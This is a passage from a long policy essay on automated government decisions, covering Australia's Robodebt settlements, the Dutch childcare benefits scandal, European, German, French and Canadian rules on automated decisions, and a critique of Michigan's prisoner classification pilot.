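A class action for compensation had also begun in November 2019, and in 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later uncovered evidence against this view. The government gave it over 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and the claimants' lawyers had never seen many of the ones made public. Two recipients used the new evidence to seek an appeal against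 the settlement. They wanted to claim that officials had committed misfeasance in public office, which means knowingly or recklessly acting outside the law in a way likely to harm someone.

In June 2026 Beach approved a further A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. People from whom the government took money they did not owe can choose A$1,750 without proving any loss. Others can get A$1,000 if they show that a debt based on averaging harmed them. Members of either group can ask for an individual assessment instead. The case settled, so no court has ruled on the misfeasance claim, but Beach thought the claim was stronger for the years after 2017, when the scheme's problems were well known.

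About 125,000 people will share the money, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Parliament has since exempted the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits; OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill as passed in September. Without that exemption, compensation for a false debt could have reduced the recipient's next benefit payment. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gives the end of 2026 for the payouts, but the estimate before the court was February 2027 for fixed payments and July 2028 for individual claims. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the company that financed the later litigation has appealed over its own share, for which Beach allowed A$35 million.

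SBS News puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so it seems to include about A$1 billion that the government demanded but never collected. The settlements alone cost about A$660 million, not counting the government's legal bills or the expense of running the scheme and then reversing it.

### Correct arithmetic for the wrong rule

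Robodebt had most of the features that make a task suitable for software: a huge number of similar cases, numerical records, and a right answer that officials could work out. The Dutch probation software went wrong because it didn't calculate its own published formula. Robodebt's averaging, as far as anyone has shown, did what its designers intended, so a programmer who compared the output with the specification would have found no error. The useful test would have been to collect payslips from a few dozen casual workers, calculate by hand what they were entitled to under the statute, and check whether the software's results matched.

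The law allowed averaging in some cases. Under Murphy's 2021 declarations, a debt was invalid if officials relied on averaged tax data without other evidence that the person earned a steady income. Sam's debt could have been valid if his employer had confirmed regular pay. The scheme skipped this step and so treated a reason for suspicion as proof of a debt.

Robodebt left recipients to find the missing evidence. A letter told them that the tax office's figures differed from theirs and asked them to confirm or update their income by a deadline. If they sent nothing, or too little, the software treated the averaged figure as correct. Some of the periods under review went back to 2010, and many people struggled to get payslips or bank statements from those years. Failing to answer is also poor evidence of a debt. If the letter goes to 100 people who owe nothing and 100 who owe money, and half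 of each group don't reply, the government bills 50 people who owe nothing along with 50 who do.

Automation also removed the official who might have investigated the mismatch before the demand went out. A caseworker could have noticed that Tess's claim began just after her job ended, and called the hotel. But an official ordered to apply averaging would have produced the same false debt, more slowly. Human checking would have helped only if the official had the time to obtain real pay records and the authority to drop the demand without them.

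People could challenge a debt, and the letters told them so. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 cases. The department did not apply these rulings to other cases, nor did it appeal to a court that could have settled the point. The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, so a successful challenge did little to help other recipients. The scheme also continued after several inquiries by oversight agencies, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Many recipients were poor or vulnerable, and could rationally choose to pay a doubtful debt because contesting it seemed harder.

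There is a reasonable case for the data matching itself. Of about 648,000 people in the first class action, about 202,000 had debts that officials had calculated mostly from payslips and similar records, and Murphy thought their claims would probably fail. The government also argued that four of the six people leading the action had been overpaid. A state may recover money it paid by mistake, and comparing tax and benefit records is a sensible way to decide whom to ask. The government could have requested pay records from employers and dropped each claim it could not prove. This would have cost more and recovered less from people like Sam, but that is normal when a debt has to be proved.

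### Whether a debt is a loss of liberty

Demanding money from someone does not confine them, and a government can later return the money with interest, which it can't do with a month in jail. If every demand for money counted as a restriction of liberty, so would every tax bill and parking fine, and the term would no longer distinguish especially serious decisions. John Rawls partly separated money from liberty, counting the right to hold personal property as a basic liberty but leaving the distribution of income to a separate principle.

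The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that lacking money is a way of lacking freedom. Railway staff will remove a passenger who has no ticket, just as they would remove someone the law forbids to travel. On his view, taking A$4,000 from a person with few savings prevents her from doing many things that she could otherwise do without interference. The means of collection were also coercive. The government could deduct money from later benefits, seize tax refunds, take money from bank accounts and sue, and it used private debt collectors.

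Refunds repaired only part of the damage, which came as much from being accused and pursued as from the sum demanded. People told the court about financial hardship, anxiety, shame at being wrongly branded welfare cheats, and thoughts of suicide. The new settlement includes a category for relatives made ill by a death that a false debt materially contributed to.

The median respondent to Stevenson and Mayson's survey thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary. If a false demand for A$4,070 is also about as bad as a burglary, 433,000 of them are as bad as 433,000 days in jail, or nearly 1,200 years. This comparison is very rough, since the survey didn't ask about debts and a state's accusation may feel worse or better than a theft. But it shows how a decision that seems minor in one case can do enormous harm when software repeats it.

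Money usually matters less than freedom from jail, but how much it matters depends on the person's finances. A mistaken A$500 bill is a nuisance to a salaried engineer but may leave someone on welfare unable to pay rent. If a government suspends collection while a person disputes a debt, most mistakes become reversible, and it can safely automate more of the work.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

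In the Netherlands, officials had a much larger part in the harm. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check, and having a foreign nationality could raise a parent's score. Staff then interpreted the rules very harshly. If a family had received €10,000 for childcare but couldn't prove that it had paid its own €500 contribution, officials could demand the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019. The authority also refused many parents an affordable repayment plan because it considered them guilty of intent or gross negligence, often on weak evidence. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

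Australia automated the calculation of welfare debts, while the Netherlands automated the selection of suspects and let officials determine the debts. In both countries, recipients had to use old paperwork to disprove an official's suspicion. The Dutch model didn't select every case, since investigators also targeted whole groups of parents whose childcare agency they suspected of fraud. Even a perfectly fair model would have sent families to officials who turned small omissions into ruinous debts. The Dutch scandal is strong evidence that a human decision-maker is not a sufficient safeguard, because officials looked at individual files and still demanded the money.

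### How discretion moves to the designers

*Automated Discretion*, a chapter by Stavros Zouridis, Marlies van Eck and Mark Bovens, explains what happens to official judgement when software takes over this kind of work. It opens with Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*, in which an assessment finds a carpenter fit for work after a heart attack, although his doctor won't let him return (Heller, *Automated Discretion in public bureaucracies*). The chapter develops an account that Bovens and Zouridis first gave in 2002, based largely on Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines.

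In a street-level bureaucracy, a caseworker meets the applicant, reads the file and has some discretion over the decision. In a screen-level bureaucracy, she still handles the case, but a computer program determines what she asks and limits the answers she can enter. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides ordinary cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff mostly build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public. The caseworker no longer has discretion, and the people who turn the law into code interpret it in advance for everyone.

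Robodebt's designers had to decide how to spread a year's income, how many years to go back, how long to wait for a reply and what to assume if none came. A bad choice on any of these points affected every case it applied to, as the error in the Dutch probation software did, and recipients couldn't meet the person who had made it. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens worry that designers can make something like law this way, without the checks that apply to legislators.

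One advantage of moving discretion upwards, however, is that a single court ruling can correct a program's rule for everybody. Amato's case ended the whole averaging scheme, but only after four years.

Senior officials and ministers made the decisive choice, in writing, to go ahead without legislation. The programmers may have had little say, which complicates the idea that power passed to technicians. "Designers" has to include the people who commission and approve a system, or an inquiry will misidentify who was responsible. Similarly, managers at ICE changed officers' decisions nationwide by changing the rules of its risk software.

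### Whether an automated decision can carry public authority

Philosophers also ask what gives such a system the right to issue demands at all. In 2016 John Danaher examined the worry that government by algorithm undermines political legitimacy. The argument is that a public decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it can understand it and take part in making it, and that opaque algorithms prevent both. One answer is that human officials are also opaque, since nobody can inspect a judge's real motives. But people need the power to make an official correct a decision as well as the ability to understand it. Robodebt's formula was simple, but understanding it would not have helped Tess if she had lost her payslips.

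Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, distinguish legitimacy from fairness, accuracy and efficiency. A bystander might set better bail conditions than the magistrate but still has no right to set them. The paper also distinguishes legitimacy from public approval, because voters can be wrong about whether a power is justified, especially when data make a system look objective. Morrison presented himself to the public as a "welfare cop", but however popular that stance was, it could not give Robodebt the legal basis it lacked.

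Stone and Mittelstadt find consent a weak source of legitimacy, because people often can neither understand an automated system nor refuse to deal with it. Someone who needs a benefit to buy food hardly consents to its terms. Another possible source is public reason, the idea that power must rest on reasons that citizens with different outlooks could all accept. Stone and Mittelstadt expect this to leave many questions about particular systems unanswered. They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation.

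Robodebt shows that democratic authorisation needs a strict definition. Approval can give a system authority only if it comes from a body that has the power to change the rule and knows which rule the software will apply. Elected ministers promoted Robodebt and Cabinet approved it, but Parliament had tied benefits to fortnightly income, a rule which Cabinet could not change. Cabinet also had a paper stating that nothing about the assessment would change.

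Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, doubts that automation creates a special problem of legitimacy. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, he argues that governments use AI in systems that were already coercive, or use it without making coercion more pervasive. They reply that automation creates a new need for justification whenever it brings in a new party, such as a vendor whose design choices affect bail, or changes the kind of power an official has.

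Himmelreich's doubt has some force here. The government would have had no more right to the money if clerks had averaged the incomes by hand, and a program that correctly applies a statute arguably needs no authority beyond the statute's. But while the government already had the power to collect real debts before 2015, automation let it pursue 433,000 people in four years with unproved demands, which its staff would have struggled to do. Stone and Mittelstadt are therefore more persuasive on this point, though more because of the change in scale than the use of a computer.

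Parliament could have made averaging lawful by basing the benefit on annual income. Australia already assesses some family payments that way, and software could apply such a rule accurately. Tess might have received less benefit under that rule, but she would have known this when deciding how much of her summer pay to save. Applying the rule to past payments would have been unjust even with Parliament's approval, because she had reported her income every fortnight, as the law then required, and had already spent the money on rent.

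## Laws and checklists that sort decisions

German law guards against what happened in Robodebt, whose managers automated a rule that Parliament had never enacted. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an agency issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits the automation. The decision must also leave the agency no discretion over the outcome and no margin of assessment, meaning latitude in judging whether a vague legal term such as "unreliable" fits the facts.

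Section 35a sorts decisions by the type of task. Other laws sort them mainly by how much a person can lose, or forbid certain uses of prediction however accurate the predictions are. These approaches correspond roughly to the criteria of repetitiveness, value and whether anyone may optimise freedom, though most laws mix them.

### Sorting by type of task

The German rule fits release dates and record sealing well, because an official who knows the facts has nothing left to decide. A companion rule in section 24 requires the agency to consider anything a person tells it that matters to her case, even if the automatic procedure would have missed it. Under that rule, Tess could have written that her hotel job ended in December, and the agency would have had to consider that before billing her.

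But a legislature can satisfy section 35a by abolishing discretion. A parole board that weighs a prisoner's whole record has discretion, so the section doesn't let a machine replace it. If a statute instead bars parole for everyone whom a named tool rates above "low", the board has nothing left to weigh, and a machine can issue the refusal. The test protects discretion that the law already grants but doesn't help decide whether the law should grant more. Germany's social benefits law is looser. It lets an agency fully automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and it doesn't exclude discretionary decisions.

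The European Union's AI Act of 2024 grants exemptions based on the type of task. The Act lists sensitive uses of AI as "high-risk" and attaches duties to them. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from most of those duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. A program that sorts incoming court papers by type would probably qualify. The developer decides whether its own system qualifies and has to document that assessment.

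The Act's exemption does not cover any system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone or predict, for example, their behaviour or reliability. COMPAS, TIGER and the Public Safety Assessment all do this, even if their arithmetic is simple. The Act therefore treats adding up days differently from adding up risk points. This distinction is right because only the days have a correct total that a clerk can check.

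The Act applies only to AI, which it defines as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging and Arizona's release-date program would probably both fall outside the Act, although a false debt of A$4,000 does a person the same harm whether or not the software infers anything. It is less clear whether the Act covers fixed formulas derived from data, as the Dutch dispute over OXREC shows.

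### Sorting by what a person can lose

Most of the Act's list is based on what is at stake in the decision. For policing, it includes tools that estimate a person's risk of offending or assess the reliability of evidence. The Act's definition of law enforcement extends to carrying out criminal penalties, so the list can also cover a prison's risk tool. For migration, it includes tools that assess the risk a traveller poses or help examine asylum claims. For courts, it includes systems that help a judge research the law or apply it to the facts. A separate entry covers decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits.

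These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July of that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on this list (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Developers will then have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs, test accuracy and design for human oversight. Public bodies that use a listed system must assess its effect on fundamental rights, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

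The duties make a tool safer but do little to restrict how a court uses it. Even if a developer documents a bail tool perfectly, a court could use it to jail everyone with a 5 percent risk or only those above 50 percent.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments but not courts, connects stakes to human involvement more tightly. It also covers software that assists officials, as well as software that replaces them. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire that places it on one of four levels:

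| Level | Likely impact on people | May software decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Yes |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Yes |
| III | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | No, a person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | No, a person must make the final decision |

Reversibility matters at every level of the directive, which suits decisions about liberty. A weakness of the scoring is that a department gets 15 percent deducted from its impact score if it answers the questions about safeguards well enough. A system that scores 55 percent starts at Level III, which begins just above 50, but the deduction moves it to Level II, where software may decide alone. Safeguards such as consultation and data checks reduce the chance of error but not the loss to a person who suffers one, and that person's case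 gets less human attention because of the deduction.

### Sorting by prohibition

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The preamble gives a reason close to Dworkin's, that people should answer for what they actually do. It lists nationality, debts, number of children and type of car among the facts that can't support such a prediction. The ban doesn't cover tools that help a person assess somebody's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

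The reach of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". A score computed from convictions and missed court dates is profiling under the Act's definition, but convictions are also verifiable facts about what someone has done. The high-risk list includes tools that predict reoffending "not solely" from profiling, so the legislators evidently expected some of these tools to remain lawful. Burgess's table, which used categories such as "hobo" and "farm boy", looks much closer to what the Act bans than the Public Safety Assessment does. Most modern tools would probably fall outside the ban if an official also considered the facts of the case.

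France has an older and in one respect stricter rule. Its 1978 data protection act provides that no court decision involving an assessment of a person's behaviour may rest on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The ban isn't limited to decisions based solely on such processing. If a COMPAS score counts as an evaluation of personality, a French judge could not cite it as a ground for refusing probation, as Loomis's judge did. A judge could still read a score and leave it out of her reasons, so the rule is easier to enforce against judges who are candid.

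French law is more permissive for administrative agencies, allowing some fully automated decisions if the agency can explain them in detail. In 2018 the Constitutional Council added that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control.

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs data protection for police, prosecutors and prisons. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state may make exceptions by law, but it must then guarantee at least the right to have a human intervene. The word "adverse" leaves more room for software that grants people something, so sealing a record automatically is easier to justify under this rule than refusing parole automatically.

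Louisiana's parole law is a good test of how far these rules agree. None of the rules applies in Louisiana, so the answers in the table are hypothetical. There might be further objections under German or French constitutional law.

| Rule | Main criterion | May a moderate score alone close the hearing? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Type of task | Probably, because the statute leaves nothing to weigh |
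| AI Act, high-risk list | Stakes | Yes, if the state meets the duties on testing and oversight |
| Canada's directive | Stakes | No, if the impact is high, because a person must make the final decision |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Prohibition | Unclear, since the score rests partly on real convictions |
| France, court decisions | Prohibition | Probably not, if a court decides on parole |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Prohibition, with exceptions | Only if a law permits it and the prisoner can get human intervention |

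The German test is the most lenient here because the harm comes from the statute, which the software only carries out. An agency that asked only whether its task was mechanical would miss the most serious objection to the Louisiana rule.

### Advice that decides

Article 11 and similar rules apply to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency can avoid them by having an official sign each decision. These rules would not cover ICE's program, because a supervisor made every final decision. Yet releases fell by about half when ICE stopped the program from recommending release.

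The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had decided. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to answer for the score, because the company would have made no decision and the bank would not know how the company had calculated it.

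The case concerned the interpretation of the EU's general data protection law, whose wording is similar to Article 11's, so courts may well extend the reasoning to police and prisons. They would then need a way to tell when an official draws strongly on a score. That depends on how many decisions would have been different without the score. The rate of agreement is a poor guide, because officials often make the decision a score would recommend without having seen it, as in Dane County. An individual defendant can almost never prove that a score changed the decision, but an agency can run a randomised trial to measure how often scores do.

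A very broad reading that counted every persuasive score as a decision might also lead courts to give up tools that help them release people, along with those that lead to detention. To avoid this, a legislature could build on the directive's focus on adverse effects, applying the strict rules whenever a score contributes to a refusal or a detention and lighter ones when it contributes to release.

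Officials can also get advice from AI tools that their agency hasn't formally bought. A probation officer can paste a file into a general-purpose chatbot and ask how dangerous the person seems. The officer does this without a prior contract or impact assessment, and the file may not record the answer. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, warns agencies about such use in *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a framework for deciding which AI systems to adopt.

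### A checklist for American agencies

A task force led by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas, produced the framework in March 2026. Its other members include police officials, a judge, researchers, civil rights advocates and formerly incarcerated people. The framework is voluntary, and readers may adapt it. An agency following it starts by defining its problem and asking whether a policy change, more training or more staff would solve it better than software.

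The agency then asks six questions about prohibited uses. The first is whether the system autonomously decides matters of liberty, such as detention or sentencing, without the possibility of substantial human review. The others are whether it impairs a person's right to contest a decision, undermines legal protections such as due process, tracks people engaged in lawful activities, selects people by protected traits in a way that unjustifiably discriminates, or systematically undermines human dignity.

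After a "yes," the agency may still go ahead if it can document that it has removed the offending feature or fully mitigated the risk, for instance by changing the design or adding a procedure. Louisiana's rule would seem to fail the first two questions, since a moderate score keeps a prisoner from any hearing at which he could dispute it. The state could fix both failures by giving him the hearing. This flexibility is sensible when used that way, but the agency itself decides whether its mitigation is adequate.

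Requiring "the possibility of" human review is also weak if agencies read it literally, because an overworked official could satisfy it without reviewing a case. Elsewhere the framework defines meaningful oversight more strictly. Reviewers need information, enough time, training and the authority to override, and they must document the review and be accountable for it. The screen would be stronger if it used that definition, because there is little evidence that officials catch a tool's errors unaided.

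Systems that pass the screen go into a grid with two ratings:

| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| **Substantial risk** | Careful implementation, with all the enhanced safeguards | Generally avoid |
| **Low risk** | Standard deployment, with basic safeguards | Evaluate costs and benefits first |

The risk rating is deliberately cautious, and the Council suggests that "substantial" might begin at 4 on a scale of 1 to 10. A system is likely to be rated substantial if it has any influence on arrest, detention, bail, sentencing or parole, directly affects access to programmes, or uses sensitive personal data. The framework also covers advisory scores, which European law can miss because its restrictions apply to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

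The opportunity rating depends on how much the system improves on current practice, how good the evidence is, whether its users and the people it affects see its value, and what it costs. The rating is relative to the best alternative use of the same money. Efficiency gains for the agency count for less if prisoners or defendants bear the risk of errors.

For substantial-risk systems, the enhanced safeguards include validation by independent experts, a legal analysis, a formal comparison with options that don't use AI, a pilot of at least six months and a full reassessment every year. People must be able to learn how the agency used AI in their case and to challenge the decision.

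RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026), a report for the same task force, observes that AI tools differ widely in how much they influence human judgement, but that people often govern them as a single category. The grid improves on that, but it puts a prison's course-matching program and a sentencing score in the same row, whereas Canada's four levels would separate them.

In September 2026 the task force published three case studies that apply the framework to hypothetical uses. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) covers software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and the use of AI to classify prisoners. According to the overview, the same technology can raise different questions depending on who uses it, for what purpose and on whom. The studies don't endorse or reject any product.

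### Michigan's prison classification pilot

On 1 December 2026, Michigan began a live test of a new prisoner classification system at selected men's prisons. The state's corrections department developed the system with Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation. Michigan holds about 32,000 people at four security levels, numbered I, II, IV and V. A prisoner's level determines how freely he moves, how closely staff supervise him and which activities he can join, according to *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, local radio station WHMI's account of the department's announcement. Prisoners at lower levels may get more access to vocational training and higher education.

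CBS News reports that assaults on Michigan prison employees rose from 299 in 2024 to 355 in 2025, and assaults on prisoners rose from 481 to 527. Most of the recorded victims were therefore prisoners. They can't move away from a violent neighbour, and the state that confines them has a duty to protect them. That makes the case for prediction stronger here than in bail, where a court would be confining someone who would otherwise be free.

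The department expects the system to predict future violence about 30 percent more accurately. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) gives the goal as reducing the risk of violence by 30 percent, which is a much larger promise. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 prisoners would assault someone in a year under ordinary security, a figure close to Michigan's recorded rate, and that high security prevents half of the assaults by the people held there. If "30 percent better" means finding 30 percent more of the future attackers without using more high-security places, the result is this:

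| Per 1,000 prisoners | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Held at high security | 200 | 200 |
| Future attackers among them | 10 | 13 |
| Assaults prevented | 5 | 6.5 |
| Assaults that still happen | 25 | 23.5 |

Violence falls by 6 percent, and 187 of the 200 people at high security would not have attacked anyone. The true numbers could be better or worse, but better predictions improve safety only through what staff do with them. The department could also mean something else by 30 percent. Cartwright (2026) points out in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the announcement doesn't explain how the department calculated the figure, what information the system uses, whether staff can override it or how the department will detect bias.

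The Council's studies rate no real agency's system, so the application of its grid to Michigan that follows is the author's own.

The framework covers the pilot even if nobody calls the software AI. Knutsson (2026), in *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?*, reports that the system uses a rules-based algorithm and that Recidiviz says it doesn't use AI to classify prisoners. The Council's user guide includes any automated system whose predictions or classifications influence decisions. That is a better test because "rules-based" describes how software runs, and the rules may still come from a search through old data for traits that predict violence, as Burgess's did. The department's director has said the pilot uses "evidence-based and historical data".

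The pilot provisionally passes the screen for prohibited uses. Michigan Administrative Code's *Security classification* gives most decisions about security levels to a committee that the warden appoints, and it lets prisoners file grievances against reclassification. If the pilot leaves these rules in place, the software doesn't decide alone and a prisoner can contest the result. But a grievance is of little use to a prisoner who can't find out which facts raised his score. Nobody can tell whether the software discriminates until the department publishes the inputs.

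The risk is substantial because classification directly affects access to programmes, which is enough by itself, and can also affect release. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, an advocacy group, told Daily Press about a man who was denied parole because officials had classed him as a gang member. After a re-evaluation showed that he had had nothing to do with the gang for years, officials removed the label, and he joined a programme and went home. Under the Administrative Code, classification is not a punishment, but that describes its purpose and does little to change what the prisoner loses. The same is true of the Supreme Court's word "regulation" in Salerno's case.

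The opportunity is harder to rate. The new system can use new information at any time, whereas the old one relied on information staff collected on a schedule. If it lowers a prisoner's level soon after his behaviour improves, it avoids a fault of the Illinois tables and TIGER, which gave prisoners little reason to change. Recidiviz's *Dynamic Classification* describes the organisation's general product, which may differ from Michigan's version. It mentions features that would help, such as finding prisoners who are ready for a lower level and recording every override so that managers can see where the scoring fails.

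The evidence for the system is weak because the 30 percent figure is a forecast by the agency that wants it, with no published method or independent check. The head of the prison officers' union told CBS News that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the department's wider safety plan and hoped for changes in how it classifies and houses prisoners. Crampton objects to classification as a whole, which he thinks is backwards because people at higher levels get fewer programmes.

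By the Council's standards, the opportunity is low for now and the risk is substantial, which puts the system under "generally avoid". That verdict would be unhelpful for a pilot, since the framework counts pilots among the best sources of evidence and an agency can't have the results before it starts. However, the framework lets an agency proceed if it compares the alternatives and justifies its choice in writing. A limited trial therefore seems defensible, but extending the system to all 32,000 prisoners does not, at least until June 2027, when the pilot would have run for the six months the Council recommends.

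The pilot will be hard to interpret unless the department designs it carefully. If a prisoner with a high score goes to Level V and attacks nobody, the forecast may have been wrong or the tighter security may have worked. Assaults may also fall because the department is adding high-security beds and changing its protection units at the same time. The department could score everyone under both the old and new systems, let the new score affect placement in only a random half of the cases where the two disagree, and compare assaults in the two halves. It should also count how many people move up and down, by race, and how many lose a course or a job as a result. The department says other states are waiting for the results, so a mistake in interpreting them could spread beyond Michigan.

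### Who sets the exchange rate

In the invented Michigan example, 200 people spend a year at high security to prevent 6.5 assaults, or about 31 years of stricter custody for each assault prevented. Under the old system, the figure was 40 years. Whether 31 is acceptable depends on how bad high security is and how serious the assaults are. The Administrative Code requires the least restrictive level consistent with safety and other aims, but it doesn't set a number. In practice, the threshold for high security may depend on the supply of beds. Michigan has announced 870 more high-security beds since January 2026, and if staff fill whatever beds they have, the threshold will fall as the department builds more.

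None of the laws that sort decisions sets this number either. The AI Act requires accuracy without specifying how much predicted danger justifies detention. At the upper levels, Canada's directive requires a human decision-maker, who then chooses the rate case by case. The Council tells agencies to decide how large an improvement would justify the investment, but not how much liberty they would give up for that improvement.

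Section 35a comes closest to settling who should choose, although it wasn't written for risk scores. When the law leaves no discretion, the legislature has already made the trade. Otherwise, an official must make it and can't pass the choice to a machine. An advisory score with built-in cut-offs fits neither case, because the legislature hasn't chosen the cut-off between "medium" and "high", and the official who reads the label usually doesn't know what it is. A developer or a middle manager chose the cut-off, often for a different purpose, as happened with TIGER.

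Every score with a cut-off already implies how many people will be restricted, and for how long, to prevent one harm of a given kind. Leaving that figure out of the law makes it harder to find, but there are good reasons not to write a single figure into every statute. Assaults differ, prisoners differ, and legislators who have just read about a terrible crime may choose badly. New Jersey's lawmakers moved the cut-off for gun charges after the system was already running, and others could do so with less care. A modest addition to the Council's checklist would require the agency to state the figure it is prepared to accept before it adopts a tool, and the head of the agency to sign it along with the rest of the approval. A prisoner, a judge or a voter who thought 31 years too many would then know whom to ask to change it.
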